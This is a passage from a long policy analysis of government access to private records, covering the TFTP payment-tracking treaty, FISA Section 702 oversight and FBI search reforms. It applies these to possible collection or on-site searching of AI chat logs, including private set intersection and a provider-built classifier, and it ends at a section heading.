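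The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US body that reviews counterterrorism programs, also examined the TFTP. In November 2020, its chairman, Adam Klein, issued a statement calling the program thoughtfully designed, valuable and protective of privacy. In four nonbinding recommendations, PCLOB's staff asked the Treasury to give analysts consolidated written guidance and better training on Americans' data, involve more privacy experts, and consider further steps to promote compliance. The criticisms were modest, but the program was already 19 years old. In 2022, the European reviewers were still asking for written rules on how analysts should handle printed search results.

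### Separate storage and deletion after five years

The Treasury must keep SWIFT's messages in a secure place, apart from other data, and may not connect them to any other database. It may copy them only for backup. Auditors employed by SWIFT test the security, watch the deletions, and report to SWIFT every three months.

The treaty requires the Treasury to delete messages within five years of receiving them, unless a search has "extracted" them. In September 2020, the Treasury discovered that it had missed a deadline. It had deleted some old messages from the searchable database on schedule in March, but staff had accidentally saved a second copy while moving data to new storage. An auditor had watched the move without noticing the mistake. Analysts had never been able to search the copy. The Treasury reported it to the auditors and deleted it a week later, then set up daily notifications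 to help the auditors catch similar errors.

The treatment of extracted messages is a larger weakness. The Treasury may keep them for as long as a specific investigation or prosecution needs them, with no fixed limit. At the time of the sixth review, it counted a message as extracted even if an analyst had opened it for a few seconds and found nothing. A message that happened to match a search could therefore stay in the files longer than one nobody had opened.

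The European team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deleted these messages. During the three years, the Treasury had not identified any extracted data that it needed to delete. It was working on software that would return irrelevant messages to the main database, where the five-year limit would apply again. The Treasury also couldn't easily tell when European investigations had ended, because police forces often failed to report back.

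In 2013, a joint report by the Commission and the Treasury concluded that keeping the records for less than five years would deprive investigators of significant insight into how terrorist groups raise and spend money. Old payments can matter when someone becomes a suspect years later. However, that argument would support keeping almost any kind of record, and the treaty's only check on it is a requirement that the Treasury reconsider the period at least once a year.

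### Rights that few people can use

A European can ask a national data protection authority to find out whether the Treasury has respected their rights. The Treasury's privacy officer then checks the search logs and extracted data. The answer need not reveal whether the Treasury holds records of the person's payments, since that could warn a terrorist. People can also ask for corrections or deletion and seek redress in European or American courts.

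The Treasury told the reviewers during the sixth review that it had received no such requests for access, correction or deletion, and that no one had brought a redress claim in the United States since the treaty took effect. The Treasury's hotline received no voicemails about the program during the review period. The reviewers could not judge how well the access procedure worked because nobody had used it.

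A complete absence of claims is little reassurance, because the Treasury does not tell people when it has searched for them. If the police question someone because of a mistaken match, that person has no way to connect the visit to a payment message. The legal basis for a claim is also weaker than it first appears. Under Article 20, the treaty itself does not "create or confer any right or benefit on any person", so claimants have to rely on other laws, such as the US statute on challenging decisions by federal agencies. In practice, people depend on the overseers to spot a bad search, because they are unlikely to learn of it themselves.

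### How useful were the leads?

Officials on both sides say the program has helped catch terrorists. *The New York Times* reported in 2006 that it had helped lead to the capture of Hambali, an al-Qaeda operative whom officials considered the mastermind of the 2002 Bali bombing. The 2013 joint report gave many more examples, and the sixth review added 14, which involve foreign fighters travelling to and from Syria, the people who paid for their journeys, and an attack in Vienna. The Treasury also showed the reviewers ten classified cases.

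Demand from European investigators is perhaps better evidence, because they have no need to praise an American program. They and Europol made about two or three search requests a month in the first review period and about 14 a month in the sixth. Of the latest 508 requests, 202 produced no match. An empty result can still help an investigator, since it may suggest that a suspect is not moving money through the formal banking system.

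The figure officials cite most often is the number of leads. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission "broadly" satisfied with EU-US agreement* quotes the Commission's total of more than 58,000 for 2019 to 2021. One report can contain many leads, and a lead does not necessarily identify a terrorist or even a separate suspect. According to EU Reporter, the number of leads rose from 8,998 in one review period to 70,991 in the next. European requests only doubled over the same time, so the number of leads per request rose from about 47 to about 175. In the sixth period, it fell back to 94. The usefulness of a typical request is unlikely to have changed that much.

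American officials complained in both the fifth and sixth reviews that European countries seldom told them whether the Treasury's leads had helped. Without that information, neither side can say what share of the 58,000 leads was new, accurate or important to a case.

The Treasury also chooses most of the examples and naturally picks successes, which the reviewers cannot compare with the searches that led nowhere or wasted investigators' time. The examples also usually don't show what would have happened without the program. Police who knew a suspect's bank could have used a targeted order to request the records. The TFTP helps most when police have only a name and need to learn which banks and countries to look at, or when a dozen separate requests would take too long during a manhunt.

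The examples still make it hard to argue that the program is useless, and secrecy limits what the Treasury can publish about other cases. But they do not show whether the benefit justifies copying the payment records of people who are not suspected of anything. To estimate that, an outside body would need to take a random sample of old searches, find out what investigators did with the results, and ask whether they could have obtained the same information another way.

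None of the supervisors took on that task. The Joint Supervisory Body left proportionality to legislators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor considered the agreement's validity outside its role. The joint reviews are supposed to assess proportionality, but the reviewers mainly collect examples of the program's value, and they decline to make what they call a political judgement on the agreement.

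### The claim that the NSA went around the agreement

In 2013, journalists used documents that former contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to report that the agency was accessing SWIFT data outside the agreement. If it was, the overseers could not have known, because they monitored searches of the Treasury's database, not what another agency collected elsewhere.

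On 23 October 2013, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended. Its vote was not binding, and suspension would have needed the support of two-thirds of EU governments. The Commission held formal consultations with the Americans instead, and the transfers continued.

The Treasury stated during those consultations, and again for the sixth review, that since August 2010 no part of the US government had collected payment messages from SWIFT "in the European Union", except as the agreement allowed. It also denied having issued any other subpoenas for data stored there. Read literally, the first assurance does not cover messages that an agency might have intercepted at a bank or taken from a SWIFT site outside the EU. The published record doesn't show whether any agency did so, and the joint reviews had no power to inspect the NSA.

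Strict terms for one database therefore limit a government only if its other agencies cannot get the same records by an easier route. A treaty on AI logs would have the same problem if it bound a police agency but left intelligence agencies free to collect prompts under their own laws.

### The plan to search payments in Europe

Europeans had hoped the bulk transfers would be temporary. If someone searched the messages in Europe and sent only the matches to Washington, the Treasury would not need its own copy. The treaty promised American help if the EU built a system for "a more targeted transfer of data". The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), which approved the treaty, invited the Commission to submit a proposal for extracting the data on EU soil.

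In July 2011, the Commission published options for a European system that would serve European police as well as the Americans. The European Data Protection Supervisor supported filtering the data in Europe to reduce the transfers, but it objected to the broader plan because it doubted that protecting Europeans' privacy could justify giving their own governments a new way to search their payments. The EU did not build the system.

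The European Commission later revived the idea for a different reason. According to EUbusiness, it planned to explore covering payments within the EU that the TFTP does not capture. Its 2026 counterterrorism agenda then proposed a study of a new system that would cover euro transfers, online payments and crypto assets. The Commission wants this "EU Financial Data Retrieval System" in place by 2030 (European Commission, 2026). It would be used partly to trace the proceeds of organised crime.

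The euro transfers that negotiators kept out of the American program in 2010 could thus end up in a European one, which investigators of organised crime could also use. The TFTP has kept its official purpose for more than a decade, so a strict limit can last. But once a kind of record proves useful against terrorism, officials can argue for using it against other crimes, and they can create a new program without breaking the terms of the old one.

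### What would carry over to usage logs

The treaty's preamble rules out using it as a precedent for "any other form of data", so neither side could cite it as a promise about AI logs. Several of its methods would still work for those logs. A government could store prompts separately, record the reason for each search, let outsiders stop a search before anyone sees the results, and delete old data automatically.

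Other terms depend on the format of a payment message, which has fixed fields for names, account numbers and addresses. An analyst can therefore look up one person without reading about anyone else. The account details in a usage log have a similar structure and could be searched the same way. But prompts are free text, and a search for a suspect's name would return prompts from journalists, worried relatives and students writing essays as well as the suspect's own.

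Prompts also contain much more sensitive material than payment messages. The treaty assumes that information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life would appear only in an "exceptional circumstance", but it would appear constantly in chat logs. An analyst who opened a payment message for a few seconds might learn that someone had sent a cousin €200, while the same brief look at a chat could reveal a pregnancy or a crisis of faith. It was uncertain whether the Treasury deleted messages that analysts had merely opened, and the same doubt about deletion would be far more harmful with chats.

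SWIFT was also a single hub, whereas a government seeking comparable coverage of AI use would need copies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, AWS and others, all in different formats. Because these companies compete, OpenAI would not want an overseer appointed by Anthropic to read its customers' prompts. Each company could appoint its own overseer, but a search across all the logs would then need several people's approval. The alternative would be a neutral body that all the companies trusted.

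Copying would also undo the companies' deletion rules. A government that kept its copy for five years would hold most API prompts, and any chats that users had deleted, long after the company had erased them. Customers with zero data retention would leave little or nothing to copy, unless the government also forced providers to keep their prompts.

The most important difference is that a search of payment records is more likely to identify new suspects than a search of chat logs. Every payment has a sender and a recipient, so the TFTP can discover a financier nobody had suspected by searching for a known terrorist, even though each search must begin with an existing suspect. A chat usually involves one person and a model. If police searched copied logs for a man they already suspected, they would see what he had asked but would seldom learn of an accomplice, unless he mentioned one or shared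 his account.

Under the rules of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, a bulk copy of AI logs would mostly give the government what it could already get with targeted orders. The government could work somewhat faster, look for the same suspect at several companies at once, and still have chats that the suspect had deleted. Like targeted orders, searches of the bulk copy would miss an attacker who had confided only in a chatbot.

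To find such people, the government would have to run classifiers over everyone's prompts, which is the automated filtering that the treaty forbids. Overseers could no longer check every result in the same way. The earlier example search for plotters produced about a million false alarms, and the four overseers would need about 100 years to check them at the TFTP's pace of 40 a day. If a second review cut the list to about 10,000, they would still need a year, and they would have to trust the software that had cleared everyone else.

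## Foreign intelligence collection from providers under Section 702

Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies collect a foreigner's messages from an American company without a judge's approval to target that person. A court approves the rules once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets, about 350,000 in 2025. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but collection continues for now under an approval the court gave in March.

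Section 702 matters for AI logs because the government may already be able to apply it to AI companies. There is also an unusually detailed public record of how agencies broke their own rules under the law and what made them stop.

### How the collection works

After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected international communications without going through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978 to approve such surveillance. The public learned of this in 2005, and the administration then sought the court's approval. In 2007, the court insisted on deciding itself whether each target had links to terrorism. The administration complained that individual orders took too many resources and left an "intelligence gap", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing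 America Act* (2025). Congress responded by passing a temporary law and then, in July 2008, Section 702.

Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and includes their rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching messages. The court, made up of eleven federal judges who meet in secret, can approve it for up to a year. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists four topics the court has approved so far: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking.

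Suppose an NSA analyst wants to read a foreign ministry official's email. The analyst must reasonably believe that the official is abroad and is not a "U.S. person", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. The account must also be likely to contain intelligence on an approved topic. The analyst records the supporting facts and enters the email address as a selector. No judge approves the choice, but Justice Department lawyers review each of the NSA's targeting decisions afterwards.

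The government then sends the email company a directive ordering it to help with the collection. The company can challenge the directive before the court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

Only the NSA and the FBI collect messages, but the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also receive some in raw form. The FBI receives them only for targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025. Each agency follows minimisation rules that limit what it may keep and pass on about Americans. An NSA report usually refers to "a U.S. person" instead of giving a name, and another agency can ask for the name if it needs it to understand the report. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts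 to get into critical infrastructure.

Staff can later search the stored messages for a name, phone number or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design it to return little else.

A selector for collection must be something the target uses, such as an email address. Congress has also banned "abouts" collection, which gathers messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one. An agency therefore could not use Section 702 to demand every chat that contains a certain phrase or is about a certain virus.

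### How Americans' messages get in

Agencies may not use Section 702 to target an American or anyone inside the United States. But if a targeted ministry official abroad emails a friend in Chicago, the NSA collects the email, including whatever the friend wrote. Critics have long complained that the government publishes too little about how often this happens.

Most of the political dispute is about what agencies may do with the friend's messages after collecting them. An FBI agent who searches the database for the friend's name can read emails that the agent would need a warrant to get from the email company. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls such queries "backdoor searches" and argues that they defeat the ban on targeting Americans. The government replies that it already holds the messages lawfully and that a search collects nothing new. ODNI adds that searches can identify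 the victims of a cyberattack or clear someone whose name merely resembles a terrorist's.

A foreign target's chats with an AI model would probably contain fewer Americans' messages than the same person's email, because there is usually no second person in the conversation. But the target might paste in emails from Americans or connect the assistant to an inbox. If the target were a foreign company that used Claude to answer its customers, the company's account could contain thousands of Americans' questions. The unauthorised resellers described earlier send many people's prompts through one account, which could also include Americans' prompts.

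### Could an AI company receive a directive?

The government can send a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024, that meant a phone company, a service for sending messages, a service that stores or processes data for the public, or another communications company with access to messages. In April 2024, Congress added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and places that serve food.

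The wider definition, adopted in 2024, appears to cover companies that run AI models. It no longer requires a company to be in the communications business, and OpenAI and Anthropic both provide a service and have access to computers that receive and store their customers' text. An AI company could still argue that its computers do not handle "communications", because a prompt is an instruction to software, like a formula typed into a spreadsheet, and no other person receives it.

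The government would have two good replies. First, federal privacy law defines an electronic communication to include a transfer of writing or data, and does not mention a human recipient. Pell and Salgado's argument about prompts supports this reading. Second, the company's equipment only has to be capable of carrying or storing communications. An assistant connected to a user's Gmail account may hold copies of ordinary emails, so the equipment would probably qualify even if prompts did not count as communications.

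Google is a provider because it runs Gmail, whether or not Gemini alone would make it one. It could still object to an order for a target's Gemini chats by arguing that they are not communications, but that objection would be narrower than claiming not to be a provider.

No public case appears to have tested whether an AI company must comply with a directive. Directives are secret, so a company could already have received one without the public knowing. Congress could settle the question, and one Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider.

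A directive might also let the government collect more than a warrant for stored chats would. The definition of a provider covers companies with access to messages in transit as well as in storage. The government could therefore argue that a provider with a zero data retention agreement must copy a target's prompts as they arrive, before discarding them.

Section 702 would be most useful against foreign hackers the government has already identified. If the NSA had discovered an email address that the Russian espionage group used to register with Anthropic, it might have been able to follow the group's work for months. The NSA could not use Section 702 to target an American planning an attack. A Canadian planning to attack a school in Canada would meet the nationality and location requirements, but the plan would not fit any of the four approved topics. Most fraud would also fall outside those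 topics.

### How many people the agencies target and search for

The number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025. ODNI treats each selector as a separate target until an agency learns that several belong to the same person or group, so the true number of targets is probably lower.

The FBI's searches for Americans moved sharply in the other direction. The figures up to 2024 come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), and the last is from ODNI.

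| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the jump in 2021 came from one investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. ODNI calls the latest rise slight, although it was about a third. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) had already reported the figures from an FBI letter to Congress.

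The table does not show how many Americans the FBI searched for. Starting with its 2022 figures, the FBI has counted each distinct search term once, no matter how often agents use it. One person may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also sometimes runs many searches together as a "batch job", and if one of 50 terms in a batch relates to an American, it counts all 50.

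The other three agencies reported 7,724 terms for searching the contents of messages for information about Americans in 2025, slightly more than the FBI. The NSA counts approved terms even if nobody uses them, so the two totals are only roughly comparable. A rule that applied only to the FBI would still miss about half of this activity.

### Improper searches and the reforms that followed

For several years after 2008, Justice Department reviews found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016 they found many, often caused by agents misunderstanding the rules. Batch jobs made mistakes worse because an agent could search for thousands of people with one inadequate justification. The FBI's systems also included Section 702 messages in ordinary searches unless users opted out, so some agents searched them without realising it.

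Congress amended the law in 2018 to require separate rules for searches, yearly court review of those rules, and a record of each search term that identified an American. The FBI also had to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

These changes helped expose the problem but did not solve it. That October, the court reviewed the FBI's search rules and found that the FBI was applying them in a way that violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The other three agencies already required their staff to explain in writing why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence, but the FBI did not.

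In 2019, the FBI began requiring agents to give written reasons for their searches, although they could pick the reasons from a menu. In 2020 and 2021, agents still lacked adequate grounds when they searched for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, quotes the PCLOB, an oversight board, as finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021.

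The number of searches fell most sharply after the FBI changed its software. In the summer of 2021, the FBI changed the default so that searches excluded Section 702 messages unless agents chose to include them, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. That autumn, it replaced the menu with a box in which agents had to explain the facts in their own words. The 2022 total was 96% lower than the unusual 2021 figure and 86% lower than the 2020 figure. The FBI later required its deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists, and introduced penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules.

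In April 2024, Congress wrote most of these measures into law and added others. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search for information about an American in advance, except in an emergency. The Justice Department had to audit every such search within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, agents may no longer run a search solely to find evidence of a crime. In the year to November 2024, searches fell by another 90%.

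The FBI also made fewer mistakes. In the law's first year, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127, or 1.4%, broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the basic test for a proper search: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the search was too broad, and 18 because the agent didn't have enough facts. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a similar compliance rate of 98.9%. The Inspector General relied on the lawyers' findings and did not check individual searches. After only one year under the new law, he was not ready to conclude that the problems were over.

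Several FBI and Justice Department officials think searches may have fallen too far. They told the Inspector General that agents might be skipping searches that could reveal a threat, because of the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of what some call "FISA jail". None of the agents he interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search. Nobody has studied how many useful searches the FBI no longer makes, so the benefit to privacy is much easier to measure than any harm to security.

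### Searches that the FBI did not record

The totals for 2024 leave out an unknown number of searches. That August, Justice Department lawyers learned about a filter in the FBI's main database that let agents list the people who had been in contact with a target and open one person's messages. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search. The system had not recorded these searches, and agents could run them without giving a reason or getting approval. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to apply the normal rules.

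The lawyers thought that most of these searches would have met the basic test, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search. The Brennan Center replies that without records, nobody can know how many searches agents ran or whether they abused the filter. It also cites press reports that in March 2026 the court found the FBI using a similar tool, and the NSA and CIA using others. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools, but the court's opinion remains classified.

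If those reports are right, the 2025 figures are incomplete too. The filters probably can't explain the whole fall from nearly 3 million searches, but they could easily explain the small change between 2024 and 2025.

A database of AI chats would give analysts many more ways to search without typing a name. They might ask a model to summarise an account, list users with similar interests or identify a suspect's friends. Each request could reveal a person's chats, so a government would have to record and approve every request for its search totals to be informative.

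### How valuable is the collection?

The PCLOB has examined both Section 702 and an older program that collected Americans' phone records, and it reached very different conclusions about them. Under the older program, which Edward Snowden's leaks exposed in 2013, the NSA obtained the numbers, times and durations of a large share of the calls made in the United States, but not the conversations. The PCLOB reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

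In 2023, the PCLOB concluded that Section 702 "remains highly valuable to protect national security" but creates serious risks to privacy, as Lawfare reports. Its members disagreed about reforms, but none wanted the law to lapse, according to two of them quoted by CyberScoop.

The board found much less evidence for the value of searching for Americans. In passages quoted by the Brennan Center, it wrote that the FBI "struggled" to show that these searches had unique value in criminal investigations. The government could not identify any prosecution that had resulted from one. Prosecutions are a narrow measure, because a search may also help by leading the FBI to warn a hacking victim. But the board also saw little evidence for the value of the almost 5 million searches overall.

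The government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on Section 702, according to an NPR report cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). This shows that analysts use the collected messages heavily, but not how often they could have learned the same things from another source.

The contrast between the two programs supports collecting from chosen targets rather than copying everyone's records. It is limited evidence about AI logs, because bulk copies of prompts might be more useful to investigators than bulk call records, though they would also expose far more about people under no suspicion.

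The PCLOB is now much weaker. By April 2026 it had only one member, who supported Section 702. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes doubts about the board's independence. A government that promised outside review of its use of AI logs would also need to keep the review board's seats filled.

### The lapse in June 2026

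The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it for less than two months and then let it lapse on 12 June. Under rules Congress had written in advance, existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

The surveillance court approved another year of collection in March, according to three unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms*. The court's order is not public. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey their directives and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so.

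Once the approval expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025, it had 606 targets under the parts of the law that require such orders, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. Unless the court could handle far more orders, the agencies would have to drop most of their targets or find another way to collect the same messages. In June, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

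In November, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. Some members of Congress want to add it to the annual defence bill, which has to pass every year. They include senior Democrats Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

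Opponents want the next Congress to decide on Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that the next Congress's new Democratic majority would probably reform the program. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the law to the defence bill during final negotiations, without enough debate or a separate vote. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

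### Should agents need a warrant to search for Americans?

The groups also want agents to get a warrant or another court order before searching the database for an American's private messages. They argue that the FBI would need a warrant to get the same emails from the person's provider, and that its past searches for protesters and donors show why internal approval is not enough. A majority of the PCLOB made a similar recommendation in 2023, which would have required agents to get a judge's approval before reading the results of a search for an American.

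The two Republican members of the PCLOB disagreed, calling the proposal "contrary to the evidence and unmoored from the law". Opponents of a warrant also point out that agents often search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to satisfy a judge. Agents might be unable to get a warrant to search for information about the victim of a foreign hacker, because the victim has usually done nothing wrong. Since 2024, the FBI has also made far fewer searches and mistakes.

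A compromise seems possible, judging by the FBI's figures. In 2025, the FBI used 3,934 terms to search for targets or subjects of its investigations and 786 mainly to protect the person concerned. Congress could exempt emergencies and searches to which a victim consents, and require a warrant for most of the rest. Under the PCLOB's version, the court would have to consider only searches that found something. Many find nothing, so the court would receive fewer than 7,413 applications a year, though that could still be several times its present workload.

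The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines a terrorism case in which a federal trial judge found that some of the FBI's Section 702 searches had violated the Fourth Amendment. She still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence. Her ruling, published in January 2025, does not bind other courts.

None of these proposals would require a warrant to search for foreigners' communications. Foreigners have separate safeguards, which come mainly from an executive order. If the United States collected AI chats in the same way, a warrant rule would not protect most foreign users of ChatGPT and Claude.

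### Internal approval, outside approval and expiry dates

The FBI's internal approvals worked much better once its software enforced them and people outside the FBI checked them. The FBI's own audit office could not have done that checking alone. At the time of the Inspector General's review, the unit responsible for national security audits had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. Justice Department lawyers found most of the violations, and the surveillance court pressed the FBI to fix them.

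The court's yearly review gave it influence. In February 2025, for example, it rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans clearly enough. It approved a revised version in April. But the court depends heavily on what the government reports, and it could not object to the FBI's filter before Justice Department lawyers discovered the filter.

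There is little evidence on how well judges would handle individual searches, because the FBI avoided the one requirement that would have tested this. The 2018 law required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some criminal searches. By September 2021 it had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the rule. Agents had to recognise for themselves when they needed an order. A government could avoid that weakness by having the software withhold the results until a judge approves access.

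Expiry dates have repeatedly forced Congress to return to Section 702. It renewed the law in 2012 without substantive changes, then added restrictions in 2018 and 2024. But supporters of wider powers also used the 2024 renewal to expand the program to cover drug trafficking and many more companies.

The 2026 lapse also shows that an expiry date may not stop collection. The court's approval had its own end date, so collection could continue for nine months after the law expired. To end a government's access to AI logs on a fixed day, the law would have to end every approval on that day and state what happens to the chats already collected. It should also make the safeguards last at least as long as the access. Under the 2024 law, the duty to audit every FBI search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026, almost eleven months before the current approval for collection runs out. The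 Inspector General had recommended that Justice Department lawyers continue the audits even after the duty ended.

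## Searching the logs while they stay with the company

A government can also leave the logs with the AI company and have the search run on the company's computers. The government receives only the matches, or nothing if there are too many. The EU never built such a system for SWIFT messages, but the United States used a simple version for phone records. AI companies already use several of the techniques involved for their own research and safety work.

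### One query from start to finish

Suppose an intelligence agency seizes a hacking group's server and finds 500 email addresses that the group uses to open accounts. The agency wants to know which of these addresses have accounts with an AI company that has a billion users. The agency doesn't want to show the company the list, because a leak would warn the hackers, and the company doesn't want to hand over a list of its customers.

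The agency sends the addresses, its evidence and a proposed limit of 50 matches to an approver outside the agency, who digitally signs each address. Software then compares the two lists in coded form and at first reveals only the number of matches. If there are more than 50, the search stops and the agency has to narrow its list. If there are, say, 12, the agency learns which 12 addresses have accounts, but it needs a targeted order to read any chats. The company learns which accounts are under suspicion only when it receives that order.

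| Step | What the agency sees | What the company sees | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Its own 500 addresses | The limit of 50 matches | The addresses and the evidence |
| Comparison | Codes it cannot read | Codes it cannot read | Nothing new |
| Count | 12 matches | 12 matches | 12 matches |
| Result | Which 12 addresses have accounts | Nothing new | Which 12 addresses have accounts |
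| Order for chats | The chats the order covers | The 12 accounts | Nothing new, unless the same body issues the order |

### Matching two lists without revealing them

The comparison uses private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. It relies on encryption that gives the same result whichever party applies it first.

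In a much smaller example, the agency has three addresses and the company has four customers. One address, "lynx", is on both lists. Both sides turn addresses into numbers by the same public rule, which makes lynx 20. The agency raises its numbers to a secret power, 3, and the company raises its own to a different secret power, 5. After each calculation, they divide by 107 and keep only the remainder.

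The agency raises 20 to the power 3, which gives 8,000, and sends the company the remainder, 82. The company raises 82 to the power 5 and returns the remainder, 51. Starting from its own copy of lynx, the company raises 20 to the power 5 and sends the remainder, 58. The agency raises 58 to the power 3 and also gets the remainder 51. The results match because both are the remainder of 20 to the power 15.

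| Address | Whose list | Starting number | Number after both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| kite | Agency | 10 | 39 |
| lynx | Both | 20 | 51 |
| moth | Agency | 30 | 48 |
| otter | Company | 50 | 5 |
| puma | Company | 60 | 71 |
| quail | Company | 70 | 66 |

The company returns the agency's numbers in their original order but shuffles its own. The agency therefore learns that lynx is a customer and that the company has three other customers, but not who they are. The company learns only that the agency asked about three addresses. Real systems use far larger numbers so that neither side can work out the other's secret power. Hiding the length of each list is harder, and *Private Set Intersection* (2019) doesn't address that problem.

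The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a hacker who opened an account with a new address. It also hides the agency's list from the company, which could not tell whether the list contained journalists instead of hackers. The approver's signatures are meant to prevent this, because the software would reject any address without one.

Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, tested a related method on a problem modelled on an FBI case. The FBI had collected records of about 150,000 phones near three robbed banks and found one that had been at all three. In their method, several agencies share control of encrypted records and together reveal only the phones that appear in every set. If far more phones match than expected, any one agency can stop the search by deleting its key. Comparing 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes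 on three servers, down from 116.2 minutes for an earlier version.

At that rate, searching a billion records would take about 49 days on the same machines. A large AI company could use hundreds of times as much computing power and encode its customer list in advance, so speed is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

A variant could help when a suspect uses several companies' models. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) describes a way for a government body to link records from different organisations only if all of them hold the same identifier. The method would connect a person's ChatGPT and Claude accounts if both used the same email address, so a suspect could easily avoid the link by using a different address for each.

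### What happened with American phone records

After Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested them with court orders. Each order started from a selector, such as a phone number, that the government reasonably suspected of a link to international terrorism. The companies supplied the call records for that number and for the numbers it had been in contact with. The records did not include names or what anyone said.

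In 2018, 14 such orders produced 434 million records, including duplicates, about more than 19 million phone numbers, according to the PCLOB. Each order therefore covered about 1.4 million phone numbers on average. The program cost more than $100 million over three years and repeatedly collected faulty data. Members of the board concluded that it was not worth its costs, but allowed that a better-designed program might succeed.

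The transfers were still large when the phone companies kept the records, because the law restricted which numbers a search could start from much more than what it could return. A search of AI logs could have the same problem if it returned everyone who shared a network address with a hacker, and then everyone who shared one with those people. The limit on matches therefore has to cover the whole result, including accounts found through these links.

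### Classifiers built to a government's specification

Matching addresses will not find an unknown person who describes an attack to a chatbot. Software has to interpret the text, and the company can run a classifier that looks for warning signs that it and the government have agreed on.

In 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing its most sensitive secrets. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on invented prompts, so the NNSA did not need to see users' chats. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

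The test used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the published rates imply that only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still show no false alarms in a test that small about 9% of the time. If 3% of a billion users were wrongly flagged, 30 million people would be affected.

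On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic corrected those errors by having another system review the flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic uses the classifier to police its own service. A government that wanted the names of flagged users would need a much stricter threshold because of the false alarms discussed earlier. The company and the government would also have to retest the classifier whenever either of them changed it.

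### Summaries that name nobody

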